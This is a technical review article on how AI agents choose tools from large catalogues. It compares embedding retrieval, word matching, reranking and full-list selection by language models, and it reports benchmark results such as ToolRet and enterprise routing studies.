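# Choosing tools from large catalogues: embedding retrieval, language-model selection and the use of history

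## What it means to choose a tool, and how the choice is scored

A language model on its own only produces text. To look up an order or send an email, it needs software around it that can act, usually in the form of tools, which are functions the model can call. Each tool has a name, a description in ordinary language and an input schema, which lists the function's arguments and their types. The text of these three parts in the model's context (everything the model reads before it answers) is the tool definition. An AI agent is a language model that calls tools in a loop, reading what they return, until the task ends. The catalogue is the full set of tools the agent can choose from.

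A coding agent can get by with a file system, a command line and little else, but an agent that does office work across many applications needs far more tools. *Tool Recommendation for Multi-Step Agents* (Partee, Stevens and colleagues, 2026) describes the catalogue of Arcade, a company whose platform runs tool calls for business agents. The catalogue holds about 8,200 tools, and their definitions together exceed the context window of every model tested. Arcade's customers mostly deal with this by picking tools by hand. The median list starts with 30 tools, and an agent with such a list can do only what the person who chose them foresaw.

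Many of these tools reach agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard by which programs known as servers offer tools to AI agents. Before it, developers wrote a separate integration for each application. In July 2026 the project's maintainers, writing as Model Context Protocol (2026), put downloads of their main development kits at close to half a billion a month. Under the standard a definition is a short piece of structured text, along these lines:

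```json
{
  "name": "find_order",
  "description": "Find a customer's order by date or item",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": { "date": { "type": "string" } }
  }
}
```

### One step of an agent

Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on its Claude models, describes tool use as a loop. The developer's application sends the model the conversation so far and the tool definitions. The model returns either prose or a structured request containing a tool's name and arguments. The application runs the function, adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back, and the cycle repeats until the model replies without a call. The model does not receive the code behind a tool, so it can base its choice only on the wording of the definitions, the conversation and earlier results.

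With MCP, the application first requests a list of tools from each server and later forwards the model's choice to the server that provides the tool. The specification's *Tools* page (Model Context Protocol, 2026) also covers failed calls. If the model requests a flight on a past date, for instance, the server returns a result with an error flag, and the model can read the message and try again. Tool names need to be unique only within one server, so a catalogue that draws on two servers may contain two tools named `search`.

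Suppose an assistant's catalogue holds four tools: `find_order`, `send_email`, `cancel_order` and `cancel_meeting`. A user asks for Tuesday's order, and the assistant calls `find_order`, which returns the order and its number. The user asks for the receipt by email, and the assistant calls `send_email`. Then the user types "now cancel it". The correct call is `cancel_order`, with the number that `find_order` returned two calls earlier. Dependencies like this are common. In the toolkits that Arcade has optimised itself, Partee and colleagues count 504 of 1,181 tools that need an identifier only an earlier call can supply.

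### The choice as a formula

Whatever picks the tool for a step, be it a vector search, a language model or a small model trained for the job, is the selector. Yao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ACE-Router*, state its task in one line:

$$c^* = \arg\max_{c \in C} \; \pi(c \mid Q, H, C)$$

Here $C$ is the set of candidates, $Q$ is the current query, and $H$ is the history, which is the earlier conversation, including tool calls and their results. The function $\pi$ gives each candidate a probability given $C$, $Q$ and $H$, and $c^*$ is the candidate with the highest probability. The query doesn't have to come from the user. In the middle of a task, the latest input is often a tool's output, and Yao and colleagues treat that observation as $Q$ and what came before it as $H$.

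A query-only selector drops the history $H$ and uses $\pi(c \mid Q, C)$. At the third step of the example, it has only "now cancel it", which doesn't indicate whether to cancel an order or a meeting. A history-aware selector also has the order, its number and the email about the receipt.

The formula always returns a candidate, even when no tool fits or the agent should first ask the user a question. The surrounding model has to recognize these cases.

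Choosing among agents is the same problem, except that the selector reads each agent's profile and tools instead of a description and a schema. If a company replaced the four tools with an orders agent, a mail agent and a calendar agent, the request "now cancel it" would be just as hard to assign. Yao and colleagues use the same formula for both problems. They trained a selector on tool choices and also tested it on 156 cases of agent choice.

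### Three ways to choose

Embedding retrieval uses a model trained to give texts with similar meanings nearby vectors. The model converts each tool's description into a vector once, in advance, and converts the request at each step. The selector then ranks the tools by the cosine of the angle between the request vector $\mathbf{q}$ and each description vector $\mathbf{c}$, $\cos(\mathbf{q}, \mathbf{c}) = \mathbf{q} \cdot \mathbf{c} \,/\, \lVert\mathbf{q}\rVert \lVert\mathbf{c}\rVert$. No language model runs at this stage, so ranking even thousands of tools is fast and takes little compute. The ranking can only be as good as the resemblance between the wording of the request and that of the right tool's description.

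In full-list selection, the application skips the ranking and places every definition in the context, and the language model chooses and calls a tool in a single act. Commercial models work this way by default when a developer passes them a list of tools. Anthropic's *Define tools*, for example, explains that the company's interface uses the definitions to build a system prompt, the standing instructions at the top of the context. The model can compare the four descriptions with each other and with the whole conversation. The drawback is that the definitions take up context at every step.

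The third method runs the first two in sequence. A ranking step that takes little compute produces a shortlist of k tools, and the language model reads only those definitions and chooses among them. Arcade's system sets k to five. The agent describes a task in words and receives the five highest-ranked definitions. The ranking has to include the right tool, because the model cannot choose one that was left out.

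### Four measures

Let $R(q)$ be the set of tools that request $q$ requires and $L_k(q)$ the first k tools in the selector's ranking. Zhang (2026) defines two measures in *Completeness and Cost of Retrieval Structures for Multi-Tool Requests in LLM Agents*. Recall at k is the average over requests of $|R(q) \cap L_k(q)| \,/\, |R(q)|$, the share of the required tools that are among the first k. Completeness at k is the share of requests for which $L_k(q)$ contains every tool in $R(q)$. The two measures are identical for a request that needs one tool, but can differ when it needs more.

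The other two measures concern the choice and its outcome. Selection accuracy is the share of steps at which the selector, or the model given the shortlist, chose the correct tool. Task success is the share of whole tasks the agent completed.

Four invented requests to the assistant show how much the measures can differ. The shortlist has two tools and stays the same for the whole request. The "pickup" in the second row is a calendar entry, which the model mistakes for an order.

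| Request | Tools required | Shortlist (k = 2) | Share found | All found | Correct steps | Task done |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find Tuesday's order | `find_order` | `find_order`, `cancel_order` | 1 | yes | 1 of 1 | yes |
| Cancel Tuesday's pickup | `cancel_meeting` | `cancel_order`, `cancel_meeting` | 1 | yes | 0 of 1 | no |
| Cancel Tuesday's order | `find_order`, `cancel_order` | `cancel_order`, `cancel_meeting` | ½ | no | 1 of 2 | no |
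| Email me Tuesday's receipt | `find_order`, `send_email` | `send_email`, `cancel_order` | ½ | no | 1 of 2 | no |

Recall at 2 is 75%, completeness at 2 is 50%, selection accuracy is 50% (three steps of six) and task success is 25%. The last two rows lower completeness. In both, the ranking finds the tool that the request names but misses the one that has to run first, because people who ask to cancel an order don't mention looking it up. Partee and colleagues describe the same problem in real software. An agent that must find an issue in the project tracker Linear and then edit it fails if it is given only the edit tool, yet recall is still 50%.

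Zhang tested how much an incomplete shortlist hurts an agent's performance on 60 tasks in AppWorld, a simulated world of everyday apps. The agent received the 16 top-ranked tools for each task. It succeeded on all 21 tasks for which those 16 included every required tool, but on only 2 of the other 39. Part of that gap comes from the tasks themselves, since the agent still failed 13 of the 39 when Zhang gave it exactly the right tools. It completed the remaining 26, so the shortlist accounts for the difference between 2 and 26 successes.

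A complete shortlist does not guarantee success either, as the pickup row shows. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (Repantis, Gawde and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes whether the system presented the right tool, whether the model chose it, and whether the call then worked. The paper measures the first two on 120 requests over a catalogue of 370 functions, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 instructed to pick exactly one tool. With a shortlist of one, the model chose the right tool whenever it was there, but it was there for only 65% of requests. With a shortlist of five, the right tool was there for 84.2% of requests and the model picked it in 87.1% of those, or 73.3% of all requests. The shortlist of one therefore scores perfectly on the model's choice alone, but the shortlist of five leads to the right tool more often.

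The value of k affects how to interpret all of these numbers. If k equals the size of the catalogue, recall and completeness are 100%. For a request that needs one tool, a random draw of k tools from N contains it with probability k/N, so a random shortlist of two tools out of four succeeds half the time. A random shortlist of five out of 370 succeeds 1.4% of the time, so the 84.2% above is about 62 times the chance rate. Repantis and colleagues score shortlists by the base-2 logarithm of this ratio, so each extra point means the ratio has doubled.

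Comparisons between test set-ups are even less reliable. BM25, an old method that ranks by shared words, averages a recall at 10 of 33.2% on the public benchmark ToolRet in Arcade's set-up and 28.4% in the benchmark creators' set-up. One reason for caution is that the labels can be incomplete. If a second server adds a tool named `search_orders` that does the same job as `find_order`, a benchmark that lists only `find_order` as correct will mark a selector wrong for choosing `search_orders`. *Tool Retrievers Are Underestimated* (2026) introduces *ToolEq*, a benchmark that lists several valid combinations of tools for each request, scores the ranking against each one and keeps the best result. Most benchmarks have no such lists, so their scores are probably somewhat too low.

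### Teacher forcing and free running

Selection accuracy also depends on what the tester does after a mistake. *TRACER* (Kher, DK and colleagues, 2026) uses both common methods. Under teacher forcing, the test records the selector's choice but puts the correct call into the context, so every step starts from a history of correct calls. Under free running, the agent's own call stays in the context for the next step, whether it was right or wrong.

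The table's third row assumed teacher forcing. The model got credit for `cancel_order` at the second step because the test had supplied the order number that the missing `find_order` would have returned. In free running, the agent reaches that step without an order number and might ask the user for one or invent one.

If every error made the task fail and errors were independent, a selector that was right 90% of the time would complete a five-step task only 59% of the time ($0.9^5$). Real agents do not match this estimate closely, because some errors matter more than others. A mistaken lookup usually does no harm, since the model can read the result and try something else, but a mistaken cancellation may be impossible to undo.

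Kher and colleagues at Microsoft give the clearest example of a gain that shrinks between teacher forcing and free running. Their selector ranks tools partly from records of past call sequences. On a customer-service test with 128 tools, showing GPT-5.4 five tools at a time instead of the full list raised its selection accuracy under teacher forcing from 57.2% to 61.9%. In free running, the shortlist only matched the full list on task success (58.3% against 58.2%), and that required a shortlist of 23% of the catalogue. Across three catalogue sizes and four shortlist lengths, GPT-5.4 did worse with the shortlist than with the full list in 8 of 12 cases. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini kept its gains in free running, with improvements of 13.7 to 15.2 points on the largest catalogue.

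The likely cause is that one wrong call puts the agent on a path that the records do not contain. Teacher forcing hides this weakness by design. With GPT-5.4 on the 128 tools, 12.7% of steps fell outside the records under teacher forcing, compared with 36.7% in free running.

Scoring each step against one recorded sequence of calls gives every selector identical contexts, so a difference in score comes from the selector and not from luck earlier in the task. But the test may accept only one order of calls when others would serve the user equally well, as when a user asks for a receipt and a cancellation together. Free running avoids this problem by grading the end state, though the details of the grading still matter. In Kher and colleagues' version, a task is a single user turn, and the run stops as soon as the grader detects that the goal has been met, or after 20 steps, so the agent never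 has to judge for itself that it is finished.

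## Embedding retrieval: how it ranks tools and where it misses

Embedding retrieval does most of its work before any request arrives. An index already holds the vector of every tool definition, a list of several hundred to a few thousand numbers, so each step needs only the request's vector and the cosines. If every vector has length 1, the cosine is just the sum of the products of matching entries:

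$$s(q, c) = \mathbf{q} \cdot \mathbf{c} = \sum_i q_i c_i$$

Systems with large catalogues usually use approximate nearest-neighbour search, which skips most of the vector comparisons but sometimes misses a close vector. Adding a tool requires computing only one new vector.

Suppose the assistant from the previous section gains a tool `draft_email`, "Write an email to a contact and save it", beside `send_email`, "Write an email to a contact and send it". The user types "email Dana the receipt". With invented vectors of three entries, the ranking looks like this:

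| Text | Vector | Cosine with the request |
|---|---|---|
| "email Dana the receipt" | (0.80, 0.60, 0.00) | |
| `draft_email` | (0.72, 0.68, 0.14) | 0.984 |
| `send_email` | (0.70, 0.70, 0.14) | 0.980 |
| `cancel_order` | (0.20, 0.31, 0.93) | 0.346 |

The scores easily separate the email tools from the order tools. The two email tools differ by only 0.004, and the wrong one scores higher. With k = 1, the agent can save a draft to Dana but can't send it. With k = 2, the language model reads both definitions and can tell the tools apart.

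### Word matching and cross-encoders

BM25, the word-matching method, adds up a score for every word $w$ of the request $q$ that also occurs in the definition $d$:

$$\text{BM25}(q,d) = \sum_{w \in q} \text{idf}(w)\,\frac{f(w,d)\,(k_1+1)}{f(w,d) + k_1\left(1 - b + b\,|d|/\bar{L}\right)}$$

Here $f(w,d)$ counts how often the word $w$ occurs in the definition $d$, $|d|$ is the definition's length and $\bar{L}$ is the average length. The factor $\text{idf}(w)$ is large for words that few definitions contain. The constant $k_1$, often 1.5, limits how much repeating a word can raise the score, and $b$, often 0.75, sets how much the score drops for long definitions.

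"Email Dana the receipt" shares the word "email" with both email tools. "Let Dana know the parcel came" shares no useful word with either, so BM25 cannot match it to them, but an embedding model may still place the sentence near tools that send messages. *Hybrid Semantic Tool Discovery for Enterprise MCP Gateway* (Saha, Wang and Manoharan, 2026) describes PayPal's search over more than 2,000 tools and reports that vector search alone, by contrast, does poorly when the query is the exact name of an interface. PayPal therefore runs both searches and merges the two lists by reciprocal rank fusion, which gives a tool $1/(c + \text{rank})$ points from each list and adds them up. The constant $c$ is often set to 60.

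Merging the BM25 and vector results can help a good deal. Tian and Guan (2026) tested this in *Toollery* on 3,396 real requests to an in-car assistant with 220 tools. Recall at 10 was 54.5% with BM25, 58.2% with vectors and 68.7% with the merged list.

A cross-encoder reads the request and one tool description as a single text and returns a relevance score. It can therefore weigh "save it" against what the user asked for, which two separately computed vectors can do only crudely. But the score depends on both texts, so it can't be computed in advance. For Arcade's 8,200 tools, a cross-encoder would have to process 8,200 pairs at every step. *MagicSelector* (2026), a tool-selection system, makes the usual compromise of finding candidates with vector search and reranking only those with a second model.

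### ToolRet

The ToolRet benchmark tests all of these methods on one large catalogue. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval Models Aren't Tool-Savvy*, built it from more than 30 tool-use datasets released between August 2023 and December 2024. After they merged identical toolsets, 43,215 tools remained, 36,978 of them web services. They also grouped similar requests within each dataset and drew one from each group, which left 7,615 requests. Each request comes with the tools that its original dataset lists as correct.

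Their main measure is nDCG at 10, which gives a correct tool more credit the higher it ranks. For a request that needs one tool, the score is $1/\log_2(r+1)$, where $r$ is the tool's rank. First place scores 1, second 0.63 and tenth 0.29, and anything lower scores zero. The table gives averages over web services, code functions and custom applications, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Method | nDCG at 10, request only | Completeness at 10, request only | nDCG at 10, with instruction |
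|---|---|---|---|
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small embedding model | 16.3 | 16.2 | 25.5 |
| BM25 | 22.3 | 22.2 | 36.5 |
| bge-large-en-v1.5, a larger embedding model | 23.0 | 22.9 | 38.5 |
| NV-Embed-v1, an embedding model with 7 billion parameters | 33.8 | 32.1 | 42.7 |
| NV-Embed-v1, reranked by MonoT5 | 28.9 | 28.1 | 30.8 |
| NV-Embed-v1, reranked by bge-reranker-v2-gemma | 35.5 | 34.1 | 47.5 |

NV-Embed-v1 was the best embedding model when given only the request, but its first ten tools included everything needed for only a third of requests. Cross-encoder rerankers did not reliably help, and MonoT5, which was trained on web-search data, made the ranking worse. Shi and colleagues attribute the weak results to the models' training, which taught them to match questions to passages, and to the low overlap in wording between requests and tools. On a scale where 1 means identical word sequences,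 requests and correct tools overlap by 0.06 in ToolRet, compared with 0.34 in MS MARCO, a standard web-search dataset.

The last column needs careful reading because each request there comes with an instruction that GPT-4o wrote after seeing the correct tools, such as "retrieve tools that process audio inputs to produce accurate textual transcriptions". These instructions evidently add words from the tools' documentation, since BM25 matches only shared words and gained 14 points. An agent that has not yet found the tool would have to write such an instruction without that help.

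Agents also finish fewer tasks when tools are ranked poorly. On one part of ToolBench, a benchmark built on more than 16,000 web interfaces, GPT-3.5 passed 50.6% of tasks with tools that bge-large retrieved, 11.4 percentage points less than with the tools the benchmark supplies.

Shi and colleagues then assembled over 200,000 training examples. Each pairs a request with its correct tools $t^+$ and ten wrong ones $t^-_j$ that NV-Embed-v1 had ranked highly. For each correct tool, training minimises

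$$-\log \frac{e^{s(q,t^+)}}{e^{s(q,t^+)} + \sum_{j=1}^{10} e^{s(q,t^-_j)}}$$

The loss falls when the correct tool's score rises relative to those of the ten alternatives, so training teaches the model to make the kind of distinction that the two email tools require. Every model ranked tools better after this training, and agents using the trained models passed 10% to 20% more tasks.

It is less clear how well such gains carry over to tools added later. *STUN-Bench* (2026) tested ToolBench's retriever, which was fine-tuned on ToolBench's own requests. On one pool of requests, the retriever failed to match the requests to tool descriptions outside its training data.

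By 2026 the scores were higher. *Tool Retrievers Are Underestimated* tested newer models on Tool-DE, which keeps ToolRet's requests but expands the tool documentation with a language model. Averaged over the same three categories, BM25 reached an nDCG at 10 of 39.4, NV-Embed-v1 40.3 and Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a newer general embedding model, 45.8. Tool-Embed-4B, which was trained on tool data, reached 52.0. The BM25 score suggests that these runs are closer to ToolRet's instructed setting than to the bare requests, so progress since 2025 is probably smaller than a comparison with 33.8 implies.

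### When the "wrong" tool would have worked

Some of the remaining misses come from labels that leave out an equivalent tool. The ToolRet catalogue has at least five tools suitable for listing historical events on a given date, but the benchmark accepts only one. Shi and colleagues defend the single label, arguing that tools which look alike often differ in their inputs or scope and that a selector should find the best fit. For example, a search tool with a language setting is better than one without for finding news articles in Chinese.

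*Tool Retrievers Are Underestimated* measures how often this defence holds. A language model first splits each request into sub-requests, one per required tool. Qwen3-Embedding-4B then retrieves 20 candidates for each sub-request, and GPT-4o-mini, instructed to reject doubtful cases, checks which of them do the same job as the labelled tool. Finally, Claude Sonnet 5 checks whole combinations, for example to make sure that an identifier from one platform isn't passed to a tool on another. The procedure found at least one substitute for 67.9% of the sub-requests and raised the average number of accepted combinations per request from one to 5.3.

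With the longer lists, the eight general retrievers gained 6.5 points of nDCG at 10 on average. For 14.5% of the requests with a known substitute, Qwen3-Embedding-4B had put a substitute in its top ten but left out the labelled tool, which the old scoring counted as a failure. The fine-tuned Tool-Embed-4B's lead over Qwen3-Embedding-4B, the general model of the same size, shrank from 7.2 points to 3.8, and the lead of the 0.6B version shrank from 6.4 to 4.5. Fine-tuning had partly taught the models which of several equivalent tools the benchmark happened to list.

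The exact figures are uncertain for two reasons. The checkers judged the tools from their documentation without calling them. The candidates also came from a Qwen3 embedding model, so the new labels may favour tools that this family of models ranks highly. The three Qwen3 models did gain the most (7.5 to 8.5 points, against 4.6 to 6.3 for the other five). Such a bias would also exaggerate how much of the fine-tuning gain was illusory, because the comparison models are Qwen3 models. Still, the substitutes seem to work in practice. On 568 ToolBench tasks, agents given substitute combinations had pass rates 3.5 to 6.5 points higher than agents with the original tools, depending on the category.

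Even on the generous scoring, Tool-Embed-4B averages 57.1, so most of the problem remains.

### Why the right tool ranks low

Embedding retrieval can miss the right tool because users describe what they want, while developers describe what a function does. Chen, Yoon and colleagues (2024), in *Re-Invoke*, give the example of a user who is planning a trip to France and wants to improve their French. The ranking returns a travel assistant instead of the language-learning tool because most of the request is about travel. Moon, Jha and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient and Scalable Estimation of Tool Representations in Vector Space*, compared requests' cosine similarity to the tools they used and to tools they did not use. With vectors made from tool descriptions, the two ranges overlapped heavily, so no cut-off could separate right tools from wrong ones.

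Chen and colleagues also point out that developers often write vague or incomplete documentation. If the description of `find_order` were only "Order lookup", its vector could hardly reflect that the tool searches by date. A thin description hurts BM25 in the same way.

Retrieval is also harder when many tools in a catalogue are alike. Moon and colleagues built test sets from three software libraries. Their best method had a recall at 3 of 73.8% on functions of NumPy, a numerical library, but only 47.8% on pandas, which handles tables. Pandas has similar functions for time series, periods, intervals and indexes, and most of the model's mistakes were about the type of data. Short requests such as "now cancel it" make similar tools even harder to tell apart.

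### How many combinations one vector can represent

Better descriptions and training might fix all of these problems. In *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) examine what embedding retrieval could not do even with ideal vectors. Suppose there are $n$ tools, each with a vector of length 1 and $d$ entries, and that for every possible set of $k$ tools, some request vector scores all $k$ at least $2\gamma$ above every other tool.

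Take two different sets $S$ and $T$, a tool $i$ that is only in $S$ and a tool $j$ that is only in $T$. The request vector for $S$ has to favour $i$ over $j$ by $2\gamma$, and the one for $T$ has to favour $j$ over $i$ by as much. Since the tool vectors $\mathbf{v}_i$ and $\mathbf{v}_j$ are at most 2 apart, this is possible only if the two request vectors are at least $2\gamma$ apart. So there must be room for $\binom{n}{k}$ request vectors with that spacing. Balls of radius $\gamma$ around them do not overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of radius $1+\gamma$. Comparing the volumes gives

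$$\binom{n}{k} \le \left(1 + \frac{1}{\gamma}\right)^{d}, \qquad \text{hence} \qquad d \ge \frac{\ln \binom{n}{k}}{\ln(1 + 1/\gamma)}$$

With $\gamma = 0.1$, a shortlist of 10 from 10,000 tools needs at least 33 dimensions, and a shortlist of 100 needs at least 233. A shortlist of five from Arcade's 8,200 tools needs at least 17. Commonly used embedding models have 384 to 4,096 dimensions, so the bound alone is not an obstacle for a tool catalogue.

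Weller and colleagues say that far more dimensions are needed in practice. In their first test, they dropped the language model and adjusted the vectors directly until every pair of documents was retrievable. For 100 documents this took more than 18 dimensions, while the formula gives 4. Extrapolating from small cases, they estimate that 1,024 dimensions would suffice for all pairs among about four million documents.

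They also built a dataset, LIMIT, with sentences as simple as "Jon likes apples" and questions such as "Who likes apples?". It has 50,000 documents and 1,000 questions, each with two right answers. All the answers come from the same 46 documents, and the questions cover almost every possible pair of them. Leading embedding models ranked less than 20% of the right answers in their top 100. BM25 came close to a perfect score because each question shares its key word with its answers. On a small version that replaced those words with synonyms, BM25's score fell by 89%, a larger drop than any embedding model's. Gemini 2.5 Pro, given the 46 documents and all 1,000 questions in one prompt, answered every question correctly.

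The dimension limit does not explain these failures, since all pairs of 46 documents fit into 12 dimensions and the failing models have at least 1,024. To find the cause, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, kept the document vectors fixed and used the known answers to calculate the best question vector they could find for each question. On nearly all of 20 datasets, these vectors reached a recall above 95%, even with a small document model. Models that had to produce the vector from the question's text rarely reached 50%. Fine-tuning helped mostly on the training questions. On the reasoning-heavy benchmark BRIGHT, a fine-tuned Qwen3-Embedding-4B had a recall of 98% on its training questions and 25% on new ones.

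The vector space therefore has plenty of room, and the hard part is learning where a new request belongs in it. Wikum and colleagues also constructed a task that a small network can solve perfectly. Any learner that sees the data only through aggregate statistics, however, needs exponentially many queries to do better than chance on it. It is unknown whether tool requests are ever that difficult, and none of the 20 datasets contains tools.

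One remedy is to store several vectors per text, usually one per word fragment, and compare them piece by piece. A fine-tuned model of this type had a recall of 0.998 on unseen LIMIT questions, compared with 0.068 for Qwen3-Embedding-4B. Garg and Shiragur (2026) prove in *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* that for some families of requests and documents, single vectors must be exponentially large, while a moderate number of small ones is enough. The extra vectors take more storage and more computation per comparison. In ToolRet, however, the multi-vector model ColBERT did worse than BM25.

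### Moving the tools closer to the requests

If requests and documentation lie in different regions of the space, another option is to change the tools' vectors. Moon and colleagues' Tool2Vec represents a tool by the average of the vectors of requests that used it, rather than by its description. For a tool `find_email_address`, these requests include "What is Anna's email address?", so the tool's vector lies in the middle of similar questions. When they repeated their cosine comparison using these vectors, the ranges for right and wrong tools no longer overlapped.

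The gains vary a lot between test sets. On the part of ToolBench that mixes tools from the most distant categories, recall at 3 rose from 54.1% with ToolBench's own retriever to 75.2%. On Moon and colleagues' test set of Amazon cloud functions, it rose from 41.9% with a model they had fine-tuned on the tool descriptions to 55.4%. On NumPy it rose from 50.8% to 53.0%, and recall at 7 fell slightly. The method also needs past requests for every tool, and a new tool has none. Language models can write the requests instead, as they did for Moon and colleagues' test sets.

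Chen and colleagues' Re-Invoke needs no usage data. A language model reads each tool's description and writes ten requests the tool could answer. The system appends each request to a copy of the description and averages the vectors of the ten copies. On ToolE, a benchmark whose documentation consists of only names and short descriptions, this raised nDCG at 5 from 0.65 to 0.78 for requests that need one tool. The description is still needed, since on one part of ToolBench the generated requests scored 0.49 alone, compared with 0.60 for the plain description and 0.63 for the two together.

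Re-Invoke also uses a language model to remove the background from the user's message and keep the aims, which deals with cases like the trip to France. This step helped most on the ToolBench requests that need several tools.

Tian and Guan's Toollery applies the same idea to a catalogue of about 79,000 capabilities. Most are skills, or written instructions for a type of task, which an agent loads when it needs them. DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote three requests per capability. To remove vague requests, Toollery then showed the same model each request with the capability it came from and eight random others, and kept the request only if the model picked the right capability. The whole run cost about $170.

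BM25 put a correct capability first for 55.3% of the requests with the original texts and for 92.0% with the generated requests added. Completeness at 10 rose from 41.3% to 85.3%. The benchmark has only 75 requests, but the 95% confidence interval for the gain in completeness is 34 to 55 points.

The effect was smaller on two other catalogues. For the car assistant, BM25's recall at 10 rose from 54.5% to 68.4%, while Re-Invoke's expansion step, with ten requests per tool, reached 59.3%. On a public function-calling benchmark with 457 tools, ordinary vector search already had 97.6% recall at 10, and Toollery added 0.4 points. A small gain is expected in that case, since enrichment can only recover tools that the ranking had missed.

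*ToolDreamer* (2025) has a language model invent descriptions of tools that would help with the request, then searches with those instead of the user's words. It reports better retrieval, but says the invented descriptions have to be good, which takes several rounds of work on the prompt. When Chen and colleagues tested HyDE, an older method of this kind, with a 2023 Google model, poor descriptions lowered nDCG at 5 on one part of ToolBench from 0.60 to 0.43.

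*Folding Pooled Usage Examples into the Tool Index Lowers Retrieval* (2026) finds that when only some tools are enriched with examples, the others become harder to retrieve. Such uneven enrichment is common in live catalogues, where examples accumulate for popular tools. The likely reason for the effect is that an example request resembles a new request more than documentation does, so the enriched tools rank higher and push the others out of the top k. In *STUN-Bench*, an index that scored each tool by its best-matching entry did 25.4 points worse on tools without recorded experience than an index of plain descriptions. Averaging the entries and including the description reduced the loss to 10.7 points. Writing requests for every tool at the same time, as Re-Invoke and Toollery do, should avoid most of this problem.

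### Ranking agents through their tools

The simplest way to choose an agent by vectors is to embed a short profile of each one and compare it with the request. But a profile such as "manages the user's calendar" may not resemble the request, even when one of the agent's tools matches it almost word for word.

*Tool-to-Agent Retrieval* (Lumer, Nizar and colleagues, 2025) puts agents and tools into one index, where each tool's entry records which agent owns it. The search takes the top N entries, where N is much larger than K, the number of agents wanted. It then goes down the list, replacing each tool with its owner and skipping repeats, until it has K agents. For "cancel Tuesday's pickup", the list might begin with `cancel_meeting`, then the calendar agent's own profile, then `cancel_order`, so with K = 2 the search returns the calendar agent and the orders agent.

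They tested the joint index on LiveMCPBench, which has 95 questions, 70 MCP servers treated as agents, and 527 tools. Recall at 5 was 0.83, compared with 0.70 for MCPZero, an earlier method, and 0.20 for BM25. The choice of embedding model mattered less than the index. Across eight models, recall at 5 ranged from 0.80 to 0.87 with the joint index and from 0.65 to 0.74 with MCPZero.

These figures are for one search per step of a question. The benchmark supplies the steps, but a deployed system would have to work them out. The figures also count agents, so they aren't comparable with recall at 5 for tools. A server in this benchmark has 7.5 tools on average, so five servers bring in about 38 tools, from which a model still has to choose.

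## Letting the language model choose from the full list

In full-list selection, every tool definition usually goes into the system prompt. Anthropic's published template for Claude begins with a line that announces the tools, followed by instructions for formatting a call, all the definitions as JSON, and then the developer's own system prompt. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* describes a similar arrangement, with the definitions written in a syntax the models were trained on.

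The model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A call consists of the tool's name followed by its arguments as JSON, so the choice happens while the model writes the name. If the name has the tokens $w_1, \dots, w_m$ and $x$ is everything in the context so far, the probability of choosing the tool is

$$P(\text{tool} \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{m} P(w_i \mid x, w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})$$

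When a user says "now cancel it", the model may have to choose between `cancel_order` and `cancel_meeting`. The two names probably start with the same token, so the model chooses between them at the next token. If the model reasons first, its reasoning becomes part of $x$ before it writes the name. It may also write several calls, or none. Developers can force a call on some Claude models, but the model then makes the call without thinking first, and Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 reject the option.

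### What a language model can read in a definition

Anthropic advises developers to write at least three or four sentences per tool and to say when the model should not use it. Suppose the description of `cancel_order` ends with "Does not cancel meetings". BM25 counts "meetings" as a match, so the sentence raises the tool's score for requests to cancel meetings. An embedding model may make the same mistake, because the sentence is partly about meetings. A language model that reads the description can take the "not" into account and reject the tool for those requests.

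The model can also check preconditions. The schema of `cancel_order` requires an order number, and if the conversation doesn't contain one, the model can call `find_order` first. It can also reason about what the user wants. If someone who ordered a lamp yesterday writes "I found one in a shop after all", no tool description resembles that message, but a model that can see the conversation can infer that the order may need cancelling and ask.

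Models do all of this unreliably, and a long list makes it harder.

### From 51 tools to 584

The most detailed measurement comes from the software company Superhuman. Gillespie and Perry (2026), in *Scaling Enterprise Agent Routing*, used the catalogue of a workplace assistant with 110 agents and 584 tools. Some agents have a single purpose, such as weather, while the Gmail agent has more than 15 tools. Several agents do nearly the same job. For example, Gmail and Outlook both send email, and Jira and Asana both track projects.

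GPT-4o wrote 4,105 test requests. The models scored above 90% at every catalogue size on requests that name the tool, such as "send a Gmail", so the main results cover only requests that describe the need without naming a tool, such as "email the team about Monday's deadline". The catalogue grew in eight steps from 10 agents to 110, with three random samples of agents at most of the smaller sizes. Every catalogue included the general assistant, the knowledge search and the web search.

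Each request has a set $V$ of valid tools, made up of the intended tool and any others in the current catalogue that would also do. If the model calls the set $P$, its score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,|P \cap V|}{|P| + |V|}$$

F1 combines precision (the share of called tools that are valid) with recall (the share of valid tools that the model called). If both Gmail and Outlook are valid and the model calls only Gmail, precision is 100%, recall is 50% and F1 is 67%.

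The table gives the average F1 for each model, first with the full list and then with a shortlist of the 20 tools whose vectors were closest to the request.

| Tools | GPT-5.4, full list | GPT-5.4, shortlist | GPT-5.1, full list | GPT-5.1, shortlist | Claude Sonnet 4.5, full list | Claude Sonnet 4.5, shortlist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 58.2 | 64.7 | 63.7 | 68.6 | 66.3 | 68.6 |
| 120 | 56.1 | 65.4 | 57.4 | 66.3 | 66.8 | 69.5 |
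| 325 | 48.7 | 58.9 | 50.4 | 60.3 | 57.0 | 64.4 |
| 584 | 42.1 | 52.5 | 40.6 | 51.9 | 45.9 | 55.9 |

When the models were given the full list, their scores fell by 16 to 23 points. Sonnet's score did not fall with up to 120 tools, but dropped quickly beyond that. Most of the loss was in recall. For GPT-5.4, recall fell from 55.2% to 37.3% and precision from 68.1% to 60.2%.

The fall in recall overstates how much worse the model became at choosing tools, because the number of valid tools per request doubled from 1.6 in the small catalogue to 3.2 in the large one. For a request with the average number of valid tools, the F1 of a model that always called one valid tool and nothing else would fall 29 points, from 2/2.6, or 77%, in the small catalogue to 2/4.2, or 48%, in the large one.

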